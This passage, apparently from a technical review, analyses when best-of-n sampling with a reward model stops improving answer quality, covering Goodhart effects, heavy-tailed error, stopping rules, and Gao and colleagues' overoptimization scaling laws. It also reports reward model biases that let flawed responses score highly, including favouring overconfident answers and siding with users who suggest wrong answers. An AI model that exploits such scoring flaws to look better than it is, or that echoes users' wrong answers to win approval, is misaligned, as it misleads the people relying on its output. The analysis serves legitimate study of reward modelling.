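
If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 260. If the means differ by 0.5 instead, n* is exp(0.25/0.18), or about 4. Halving the difference in means reduces n* to its fourth root, so a modest loss of accuracy in the reward model can move the turning point from hundreds of responses to a handful. n* is just as sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, reducing the difference in standard deviations from 0.3 to 0.25 raises n* from about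 260 to about 3,000.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough estimate of the n at which the best wrong response scores as high as the best right one, rather than the exact n with the highest accuracy. It agreed well with the observed peak in their simulations with normal scores, but it can be far too high. Suppose half the responses are right, σ_c is 1 and σ_w is 1.3. When the means differ by 0.5, direct calculation puts the peak at n = 4, as the formula predicts. When they differ by 1, the formula predicts a peak near n = 260, but accuracy peaks at about 71% near n = 16. It falls to 64% by n = 260 and nearly to the 50% of a random response by n = 3,000.

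The discrepancy arises because accuracy starts to fall while the highest-scoring response is still usually right. At the true crossing point, right and wrong responses are about equally likely to score highest, so accuracy is only about 50%. The formula also leaves out the base rate. When right responses are rare, their highest score comes from fewer draws, which gives wrong responses an additional advantage.

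### Why Taylor-Russell never predicts a reversal

In the Taylor-Russell model, if the validity is positive, P(right | z) rises with z at every score, so accuracy always rises with n, as expected quality does under the gain formula.

With separate normal distributions for right and wrong responses, the odds that a response with score s is right are

odds = p/(1 − p) × f_c(s)/f_w(s)

where f_c and f_w are the two density curves. If wrong responses have the wider spread, this ratio rises to a peak and then falls, because the wider curve is higher at extreme scores. In the example with a mean difference of 1, taking μ_w as 0, the peak is at a score of 2.45, where a response is right 73% of the time. At a score of 5, it is right only 42% of the time. Since no score gives a probability above 73%, no choice of n can raise accuracy above it either.

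The two models can have the same base rate and the same correlation between score and correctness, so a user can't tell from these two figures which model applies. Finding out requires correctness labels for high-scoring responses.

A wider spread of scores among wrong responses isn't enough to show that accuracy will fall. In the Taylor-Russell model with a base rate of 20% and ρ = 0.5, scores have a standard deviation of 0.90 for right responses and 0.95 for wrong ones. Right responses also have the higher mean, so the condition for a reversal holds, but accuracy never falls. This is because scores in each group aren't exactly normal, and whether accuracy falls depends on the shape of the upper tail. The 70.8% in the table of patterns is therefore the share of problems where a reversal would happen if scores were normal. The share with a real reversal may be much smaller.

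### The test on real reward models

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used a public collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F) and from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks. The researchers scored the responses with six reward models, most of them from the Skywork series, and simulated best-of-n selection 1,000 times for each n.

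Right responses had a higher mean score than wrong ones on 89% of the problems, but wrong responses often had more variable scores. For example, on Llama 3 8B's answers to GSM8K problems, the reward model RAMO gave right answers a mean of −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and wrong answers a mean of −4.0 with a variance of 1.4.

Those scores were also skewed towards low values, so part of the larger variance among wrong answers came from answers that scored too low to ever win in best-of-n sampling. The score distributions also often failed tests of normality. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3, on one set of answers to MATH problems, 41% of the distributions for right answers passed, but only 9% of those for wrong answers did. Skewed distributions often fitted better than normal ones.

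Average accuracy kept rising for most reward models, even though a large share of problems met the condition for a reversal. With the same Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reversals, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%, with a small peak of 16.2% at n = 256. Gains on other problems outweighed these losses.

The results for individual problems at the largest n depend on very little data. A sample of 8,192 responses drawn without replacement from 10,000 contains the pool's highest-scoring response 82% of the time, so accuracy on a problem depends mostly on whether that one response is right. For some problems, a different pool of 10,000 might change whether the highest-scoring response is right.

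### A stopping rule without labels

The formula for n* requires the means and standard deviations for right and wrong responses, which a user can't calculate without labels. Yano and colleagues estimate them from the scores alone. Their rule has four steps:

1. Draw at least 32 responses and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the right responses.
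3. Stop if the lower group has the larger standard deviation and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of responses drawn so far. Otherwise draw more and fit again, up to a fixed budget.
4. Return the response with the highest score.

The table shows the results with a budget of 8,192 responses. "Reversals" are the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as such.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with the rule | Reversals, no stopping | Reversals, with the rule | Responses saved |
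|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

The rule mainly reduces the number of responses needed, by between a fifth and a third, while overall accuracy barely changes for the Skywork models. It recovers only part of the accuracy lost on reversals. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, always stopping at n = 32 would have given 15.7% accuracy on those problems, compared with 8.6% under the rule, but it would have lowered accuracy over all problems by about six percentage points. The rule often stops too late, as expected given that n* can be well above the true peak.

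Yano and colleagues also compared their rule with five versions of an earlier stopping method. With an average of 1,024 responses per problem, their rule reached 33.9% accuracy. Three of the earlier versions used about as many responses without a very small cost setting, and they reached 32.1% or 32.2%. With an average of 32 responses, the earlier versions matched the new rule or did slightly better.

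The rule always draws at least 32 responses, so it can't stop at an earlier turning point. Yano and colleagues chose that minimum because their approximation is off by 3% to 4% at n = 32 and is unreliable for smaller samples. In the example with n* = 4, the rule would draw at least eight times that many responses.

Estimates from 32 scores are also very imprecise. Even if the user knew which 16 responses were right, and the true standard deviations were 1 and 1.3, the estimated difference between the standard deviations would have a standard error of about 0.3, about as large as the true difference. Without labels, the uncertainty is usually greater. If all the responses are wrong, the fit still divides them into two groups and treats one as right.

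Another risk is that the group with the higher mean consists of the wrong responses. If the right responses then have the wider spread, accuracy would recover at large n, but the rule might stop before it does. This condition held on 1.4% of the problems. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only when the two means differ by at least 1.0, which reduces that share to 0.4%. The share of problems where the rule could prevent a reversal also falls, from 71% to 57%. The scale of scores differs greatly between reward models, so other users would need to choose their own cutoff.

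## When higher scores stop meaning higher quality

Whether a larger n helps depends on m(s), the average true quality of responses with score s. As in the calculation for right-or-wrong answers, the winner's expected quality is the average of m(s) over the distribution of the highest of n scores. Raising n shifts the winner towards higher scores without changing m(s). About 63% of winners come from the top 1/n of scores, and about 95% from the top 3/n. At n = 256, the winner's expected quality therefore depends almost entirely on m(s) over the top 1.2% of scores.

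If scores are normally distributed and expected quality rises linearly with the score, the gain from best-of-n sampling follows the formula ρσe_n, and each added sample helps slightly less than the last. If expected quality levels off at high scores, the gain levels off too. If expected quality declines at high scores, the quality of the selected response peaks at some n and then falls.

### Three reward models with the same validity

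A single correlation can't tell these cases apart. Suppose three reward models have normally distributed scores. Let z be the standardized score, and measure quality in standard deviations from the average for the prompt. The three curves are:

- Straight: m(z) = 0.4z
- Flattening: m(z) = 0.475 × min(z, 1) + 0.04
- Bending: m(z) = 0.4z − 0.15(z² − 1)

All three reward models have a validity of 0.4. The squared term in the bending curve does not affect validity, because z and z² are uncorrelated when z is normal. The table shows the gain from best-of-n sampling in units of σ.

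| n | Straight | Flattening | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 0.52 | −0.15 |

A trial of best-of-2 sampling would show no difference between the two reward models. At n = 256, the one whose scores rise in a straight line with average quality improves quality by more than a standard deviation, while the one whose curve bends improves it by almost nothing. The second model is unusually good at spotting bad responses. Between scores of −2 and −1, average quality rises by 0.85σ, compared with 0.4σ for the straight-line model. In the correlation, this strength at low scores offsets the model's failure at high scores.

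To tell which curve is right, a developer needs quality labels for responses with very high scores. At z = 3, the straight curve predicts quality 1.2σ above average, and the bending curve predicts average quality. Only about one response in 740 scores above 3, so a random sample of 300 labelled responses would probably contain none. But scoring needs no human labels, so the developer could score 15,000 responses and label only the 20 or so that score above 3. That would be enough to tell 1.2σ from zero.

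### Regressional and extremal effects

People often explain a falling curve with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the name covers several distinct failures, two of which matter most here.

The regressional effect is the winner's curse, in which lucky errors inflate the top scores. It is the only effect on the straight curve, where it makes selection inefficient but not harmful.

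The extremal effect occurs when responses with extreme scores differ in kind from the rest, and the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds for them. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline they measured on GSM8K to this effect. In their explanation, a large n favours atypical responses, unlike those in the reward model's training data, and some of them score highly because of superficial patterns.

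Purely random error is harmless when it is normally distributed, because it then produces only the regressional effect, but this is not true of every kind of random error.

### Random error with light and heavy tails

If the score is S = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an error independent of V, and both are normally distributed, then expected quality rises linearly with the score, with slope Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains why this result depends on the normal distribution.

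Under a standard normal distribution, values become much rarer with each further step from the average. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above. A high total is therefore more likely to combine some quality and some error than to come entirely from one of them. If V and X are both standard normal, a score of 6 with 3 from quality and 3 from error is about 8,000 times as likely as one with 0 from quality and 6 from error.

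A heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common, reverses this. Suppose V and X both have densities proportional to exp(−√|x|). A score of 100 made up of 50 and 50 is then about 63 times less likely than one made up of 0 and 100. High scores come almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error, and if one of the two has a heavier tail, it accounts for nearly all of them. For tails of the form exp(−xᶜ), high scores become lopsided in this way when c falls below 1.

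Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both outcomes for a rule that accepts any response with a score above a threshold t:

- If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of accepted responses returns to the unselected average as t grows.
- If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

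Both results also apply to best-of-n sampling, because the winner's distribution is a weighted mixture of the distributions above different thresholds. A larger n shifts the weight to higher thresholds.

Suppose a reward model ordinarily has a validity of 0.4, but for one response in 1,000 a glitch adds a random amount to the score, so large that quality no longer affects which response is chosen. The glitch is as likely to hit a good response as a bad one. The expected gain is then 0.4σe_n if the batch contains no glitch and zero if it contains one, which averages to 0.999ⁿ × 0.4σe_n. This average reaches 0.91σ at n = 128, falls to 0.48σ at n = 1,000 and is practically zero at n = 10,000.

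Thomas and Kwa call a return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart". When a reader objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe, they replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model losing an earlier skill completely. In best-of-n sampling, it means that a user generates thousands of responses and gets one that is, on average, only as good as a single random response.

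If the reward model's error is independent of quality, the expected quality of responses scoring above any threshold is at least the unselected average, a proof Thomas and Kwa set as an exercise. So if a quality curve clearly falls below its value at n = 1, the errors must depend on quality. They must also depend on quality in the reversals where Yano and colleagues find that wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones, because independent error would give both groups the same spread.

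### Which kind of error do reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They generated 16,000 short texts with the chat model Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. Scores for random token sequences were also close to normal for the smaller reward model, but the results for Starling were ambiguous. The chat model's texts are more relevant because few users would sample random tokens.

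Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequences it found had only modestly high scores. One had a probability of about e^−1340 under the language model, so best-of-n sampling would not produce it at any feasible n.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. The 16,000 texts started from different random tokens, so their scores show the spread across many prompts rather than within one. A light-tailed total score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

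Light-tailed error that is independent of quality should never cause overoptimization, but earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on quality, though they say the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails.

### When errors depend on quality

Higher scores can stop meaning higher quality even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example. Let the quality V be standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 if V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is thus noisy on ordinary responses and perfect on very good and very bad ones.

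This reward model is more accurate than one whose error has a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, with a validity of 0.52 instead of 0.45. But an outstanding response gets a score equal to its quality, which is rarely above 3. A mediocre response can score 5 or 6 by luck, so the highest scores go to mediocre responses.

| Score | Average quality, noise everywhere | Average quality, noise only on ordinary responses |
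|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.56 |

The scores of the more accurate reward model have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the drop from 0.88 to 0.29 happens between about one and two standard deviations above average. At n = 256, the gain is about 1.3σ with the less accurate reward model and about 0.35σ with the more accurate one.

Kwa and colleagues put the limit of average quality in this example at 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because the ordinary responses with quality near 1 need the least noise to reach a high score. Their point still holds, since average quality would grow without limit if the noise had the same distribution for every response.

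Several readers of the forum post considered independence its weakest assumption, and Thomas and Kwa agreed that it fails in practice. For example, more ambitious plans tend to vary more in value and are harder to evaluate. Dependence can also help. A formal proof may be both excellent and easy to check, so the reward model makes its smallest errors on the best work without also giving high scores to mediocre work.

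### What average error can guarantee

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much quality best-of-n sampling can lose in the worst case when the user knows only the average size of the reward model's errors. They make no assumption about the shape of those errors.

Their result has three ingredients. R is the range of possible quality. The root mean squared error ε measures how far scores are from true quality on the language model's ordinary responses. Coverage, C, measures how hard it is to draw responses as good as those of some ideal selector. If the ideal selector always returned a random response from the best 1% of the model's output, C would be 100. The loss is the ideal selector's expected quality minus that of best-of-n sampling. Once n is large enough relative to C, and leaving out constant factors, the loss is at most

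R × C × ln(R/ε) / n + ε√n

The term divided by n reflects the risk that the batch contains no good response, which falls as the batch grows. The √n term reflects the risk of choosing a response that the reward model scores too high. Best-of-n sampling makes any given response at most n times as likely as a single draw would, so the mean squared error among winners is at most nε² and their average error is at most ε√n.

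Errors reach roughly this size only if they are concentrated among the winners. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and a reward model is exact on 99% of responses but overrates the other 1% by 0.5, enough to put them at the top. Its root mean squared error is 0.05. At n = 100, an overrated response wins 63% of the time, so the average error among winners is 0.32, compared with the formula's limit of 0.5. Another reward model might be off by exactly 0.05, up or down, on every response. It has the same ε, but the response it picks is never more than 0.1 worse than the best of the n, however large n is.

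Balancing the two parts gives an n proportional to (R × C × ln(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3). Ignoring the logarithm, halving the reward model's error ε raises this n by a factor of only about 1.6 and lowers the guaranteed maximum loss by about 37%. The formula is of little use for choosing an actual n because its constants are unknown, and C and ε are rarely known for a given prompt.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be much better. For any sufficiently large n, there are cases in which best-of-n sampling loses ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with the best n, its worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas a more cautious selection rule can achieve a loss proportional to ε. If no response is much more likely under the ideal selector than under the language model, best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n nearly matches that rate.

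These bounds describe the worst case, and a typical reward model may behave far better. In the earlier example with normal scores and a validity of 0.4, the winner's score overstates its quality by 1.9σ at n = 1,000, while the √n limit would allow about 35σ. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative. Their theory shows that a large n can hurt results even when the reward model's average error is small, but not that it usually does.

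### Scores crowded near the maximum

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adds the shape of the score distribution to this kind of analysis. It rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and describes the top of the distribution with a number κ, where the share of responses that score within u of the maximum is roughly u^(1/κ). About one response in 100,000 scores above 0.9 when κ = 0.2, compared with about 63% when κ = 5.

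Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many responses score near the top of the scale. In the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, the term describes the errors rather than the scores, and it requires arbitrarily extreme values, which scores with a maximum can't have.

Their analysis compares two ways of choosing a response at random, both of which give higher-scoring responses a better chance. One increases the weight exponentially with the score and, at its most aggressive, approaches ordinary best-of-n sampling. The other, from Huang and colleagues, increases the weight only linearly. The exponential rule has better bounds when high scores are rare, because it is better at picking out the few high scorers. The linear rule has better bounds when high scores are common. With κ = 5, the average response already scores 0.83, so selection can raise the score by at most 0.17,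 and even small errors can outweigh that gain.

Because κ depends on the prompt, the right strength of selection may too. Hsu and colleagues estimated κ from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts in AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and found values ranging from light to heavy tails. Their method uses the estimate to move between the two rules for each prompt. The estimate is practical because it needs no quality labels, but it can't show whether the top-scoring responses are good. Two reward models could produce identical scores even if one had a rising curve and the other a falling curve. The estimate is also noisy with fewer than about 50 responses, and it can be inaccurate when the distribution has several peaks.

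### Ability tests at the top of the scale

Employers have long asked whether the relation between scores and performance flattens at high scores. On the "good-enough" view, ability matters only up to a threshold. Earlier research, including a 1990 study by Coward and Sackett, had supported a straight line. But Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) note in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* that such tests of linearity were not sensitive enough to detect a change at the very top.

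The researchers therefore looked directly at the top of the score range in four large data sets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*, one contained SAT scores and first-year grades for more than 150,000 students who entered 110 colleges in 2006. Another contained Army aptitude test scores and later work ratings for more than 5,000 soldiers. The other two contained high-school test scores and college grades.

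In every data set, performance kept rising with the score. Arneson and colleagues report that the relation was often stronger at the top than at the bottom, the opposite of what the good-enough view predicts. If reward models behaved the same way, the gain formula would understate the benefit of a large n. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions*, a review of the evidence, lists the idea of a threshold "beyond which scores cease to matter" among five persistent beliefs about ability tests.

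The student data include enough top scorers to be relevant to strict selection. The top 1/256 of 150,000 students is almost 600 people, while the same share of 5,000 soldiers is only about 20. The difference between the test and a reward model is a greater obstacle to applying these results. It is hard to get a top score on a mathematics test without being good at mathematics, but a response can get a high score from a reward model by looking better than it is.

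### Faking

Personality tests have this weakness. An applicant who claims to be always punctual and calm under pressure gets a good score whether or not the claim is true. If some applicants exaggerate and others don't, selecting only the top scorers favours those who exaggerate. In a 2003 laboratory experiment by Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton, people with an incentive to score well made up a growing share of those selected as the fraction selected shrank.

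Suppose one applicant in ten exaggerates, that exaggeration adds one standard deviation to the score, and that exaggerators are as good at the job as everyone else. They make up 33% of the top tenth, 56% of the top 1% and 74% of the top 0.1%. Strict selection is still not harmful, because average performance rises with the score at every point. With a validity of 0.4 among honest applicants, an exaggerator performs 0.4σ worse than an honest applicant with the same score, and this gap is the same at every score.

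A larger bonus can make average performance fall as scores rise. If P is the share of exaggerators at score s, and exaggeration adds b standard deviations to a score, average performance is 0.4(s − bP). Its slope is 0.4(1 − b²P(1 − P)), which is lowest where half the people are exaggerators. The slope is negative at some scores only if b is more than 2, regardless of the validity or how rare exaggeration is. A smaller bonus is enough if exaggerators are also worse at the job.

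Suppose 1% of the responses in best-of-n sampling have a flaw that adds three standard deviations to their score. Average quality is 0.80σ above the mean at a score of 2.5, but only 0.44σ at 3.5, where four out of five responses have the flaw. It recovers to 0.80σ at a score of 5, where nearly all responses have the flaw and differences in score reflect quality again. Only about one response in 4,400 scores that high, so a user who stopped at n = 500 would see the decline but not the recovery.

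### Flaws in current reward models

How large such bonuses are in practice is partly known. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one with the highest average on RewardBench 2, for features that raise or lower the score without changing the quality:

- **Length.** An older reward model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, which developers had trained to avoid this, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one.
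- **Confidence.** All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to right answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average.
- **Agreement with the user.** On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, it sided with a user who suggested a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
- **Style.** Scores depended weakly on how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4.

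Of these biases, Fein and colleagues measured only length bias among the candidates for a single prompt, and it was small. With 64 candidates per prompt, the average absolute correlation between score and length was 0.10 on general instructions and 0.08 on GSM8K. If scores and lengths were both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.10 would make the highest-scoring of 64 candidates only about a quarter of a standard deviation longer or shorter than average. Removing most of the bias raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias alone is therefore unlikely to cause a sharp decline, though a correlation over all 64 candidates could miss a stronger effect among the top few.

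Agreement with the user is more worrying. When a user suggests a wrong answer, some candidates will repeat it and others will correct it, so the bias can directly affect which one is selected. The reward model from the Allen Institute for AI favored agreement with the wrong user 58% of the time. On prompts where a reward model does this consistently, every increase in n makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Fein and colleagues removed much of the length and confidence biases by deleting one direction from the reward model's internal activity. Doing the same for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right.

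A reward model can also pick good solutions for reasons that have little to do with the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question before a small reward model scored solutions to mathematics problems. Best-of-16 sampling raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question included, and to 66.1% without it. The reward model could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones mostly by their internal coherence. It did use the question when it had one, since changing the numbers in the question altered the scores considerably. But if coherence determines most of the score, a fluent and consistent solution based on an early mistake could easily get the highest score.

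A flawed response that scores highly has a similar effect to a faked personality test, but it arises differently. Applicants exaggerate because they know the job depends on the test, and they learn from each other which answers score well. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so flawed responses keep appearing at the same rate, and only their share among the winners changes. A developer who suspects a particular flaw can count how often it occurs among winners at n = 4, 32 and 256, without labelling any responses for quality. A rising count shows that the reward model favours the flaw, but as with the exaggerating applicants, it doesn't by itself show that quality has begun to fall.

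## Comparing the prediction with measured overoptimization

Under the normal model, the gain from best-of-n sampling never falls as n grows, but if the reward model gives its highest scores to flawed responses, the gain peaks and then falls. Researchers need quality labels for the selected responses at many values of n to find out which happens in practice, and human labels on that scale are very expensive.

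### A reward model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. Given two responses to a general instruction, it always labeled the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-n sampling and scored the selected responses with the gold model. Since the gold model defines true quality in this experiment, measuring quality at any n takes only computing time.

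The winners' gold scores rose with n at first and later fell. A simple law fitted the curves well:

gold gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the model's ordinary ones, α is the slope at the start of the curve, and β determines how fast the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on a new run up to n = 60,000, so the curve beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction.

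Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and β was smaller for larger proxies. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. Selection gained less when a 6-billion-parameter language model wrote the responses instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same d. This suggests that the position of the peak depends mainly on the reward model, although only two language models were compared.

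### The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given response. A random response is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The winner of n has a density of nuⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n sampling makes a response at position u that many times as likely as a single draw does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio among winners:

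KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u among winners) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n among winners. The result is 0.64 for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. OpenAI explains in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling that ln n would be a natural first guess, because picking the best of n is similar to drawing from the top 1/n of responses.

The formula for the KL divergence is exact only if two draws never have the same score. Otherwise it is an upper bound. If each response is paired with a random number that breaks ties, the formula is exact for the pair, and ignoring the number cannot increase the divergence. The difference can be large for short answers. If the highest-scoring answer to a question makes up 10% of the model's output, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30, however large n is, but the formula already gives 2.33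 at n = 27.

*Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* uses KL divergence as its horizontal axis mostly because earlier work on reinforcement learning did, the researchers said in a forum discussion of the paper. It turned out to be a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement, and its gold scores follow a different law, d(α − β ln d). OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 before true quality began to fall, and that best-of-n sampling would need n = 60,000 to reach that. This doesn't make 60,000 a safe n, because true quality peaks at a smaller KL divergence under best-of-n sampling.

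### A whole curve from one batch

Measuring a curve doesn't require a new batch of responses for every n. Suppose a user has N scored and labelled responses to a prompt, ranked from the lowest score (rank 1) to the highest (rank N). Of all the possible subsets of n responses, the response with rank i wins those in which the other n − 1 members rank below it. Averaging over the subsets gives

estimated quality at n = Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × (quality of the response with rank i)

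where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, and it uses the labels much more efficiently than repeated random draws do. When responses tie, Gui and colleagues give each the average quality of the tied group, which is what random tie-breaking would produce on average.

For example, suppose four responses have qualities of 50, 60, 80 and 70, in order of increasing score. The estimates are 65 for n = 1, 71.7 for n = 2, 72.5 for n = 3 and 70 for n = 4. The estimate falls at n = 4 because it depends only on the highest-scoring response. Averaging over many prompts makes the estimate at n = N more reliable, but it still uses only one response per prompt. The points on the curve are also computed from the same responses, so a smooth curve can still be badly wrong.

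A measured peak is subject to the winner's curse, because the highest point on a noisy curve is high partly by luck. Gui and colleagues therefore count a fall from the peak as real only if its confidence interval excludes zero after accounting for how the peak was chosen.

### Theory and data on one axis

The normal model's prediction can be plotted against Gao's d as well:

| n | d | e_n | e_n / d |
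|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 2.13 | 2.83 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 1.35 |

Since e_n is about 1.3d throughout this range, the predicted gain ρσe_n is nearly linear in d, with slope 1.3ρσ. Fitting Gao's law to the normal model would give a β slightly below zero, so a clearly positive β measures how far a reward model departs from the normal model's prediction.

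Even a perfect reward model couldn't do much better than this line. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if true quality is normally distributed, no selection method can gain more than σ√(2 × KL), which is 1.41σd. Best-of-n sampling with a perfect scorer gains 1.3σd, over 90% of that limit.

Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy's own score to the regressional effect (the winner's curse), and β mostly to the extremal effect of unusual responses. A curve of roughly this form arises when average quality departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to the square of the score, as in the "bending" reward model described earlier. That model's gain peaks at n = 8 or 9.

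The following conversions are new calculations and do not appear in the paper:

- ρσ is about α/1.3.
- The peak is at d = α/(2β), or n ≈ exp(1 + (α/2β)²).
- The gain at the peak is α²/(4β), exactly half of what the straight line αd predicts there.

(One of the paper's captions gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at the peak.)

The peak n is very sensitive to β. If α/(2β) is 1.5, the peak is at n = 25, and halving β moves it to about 22,000. A modest improvement in a reward model's behaviour at high scores could therefore make the peak irrelevant in practice. An estimate of the peak from a curve that covers only a small range of n will also be very uncertain.

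Calculating ρ from α also requires σ, the spread of quality among responses to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. If that variance includes differences between prompts, σ is less than 1, and α/1.3 understates the proxy's validity.

### Five curves converted

Gao and colleagues show their values of α and β only as points on a plot, but Gui and colleagues published enough numbers to recover the constants for five other curves. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Reward models then scored the same answers in several formats: with the question, without it, with a placeholder in its place, or with the wrong question.

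For each curve, Gui and colleagues report how far accuracy falls from its peak to n = 256 and how much more often the top 1% of responses are right than the average response. A random response from the top 1% is about as strongly selected as a winner at n = 160, so the second number approximates the gain in accuracy at that n. The two numbers determine α and β, from which we can calculate where the peak should be. This calculation does not use the measured peak, so we can check the prediction against it.

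| Reward model and input | α | β | Validity from α | Validity from pairwise accuracy | Predicted peak n | Measured peak n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, with question | 0.069 | 0.021 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 39 | 64 |
| Tulu-3 8B, placeholder | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 28 | 96 |
| Tulu-3 8B, wrong question | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 16 | 16 |
| Tulu-3 8B, answer only | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 4 | 4 |
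| Skywork Qwen3-4B, wrong question | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 8 | 8 |

Validity here is the correlation between the reward model's scores and right-or-wrong labels. The second estimate uses the earlier result that the gain from sampling two responses instead of one is σ²(2a − 1), where a is the pairwise accuracy. Both estimates assume a within-prompt σ of 0.25, chosen to make them agree in the first row, so only the other four rows test whether they agree.

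Gao's law locates the peak almost exactly in three of the five cases. In the other two, the top of the curve is nearly flat, so the error has little effect on accuracy. By the fitted curves, using n = 64 instead of 39 lowers accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, and using 96 instead of 28 lowers it by 0.3. The law is less reliable near the start of the curve. In the answer-only case, it implies about twice as much validity as the pairwise accuracy implies, so its α is at best a rough guide to validity.

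Of the five falls in accuracy, only the one in the answer-only version is statistically clear. Accuracy there drops 6 percentage points from its peak by n = 256, to below that of a random answer. The other four falls could be noise around a plateau. Gui and colleagues point to the change of format as the cause of the clear fall, since the answer-only version dropped the usual chat layout as well as the question. The missing question doesn't explain it, because the reward model did nearly as well with a placeholder as with the question itself. Developers can avoid this kind of overoptimization by scoring responses in the format the reward model was trained on.

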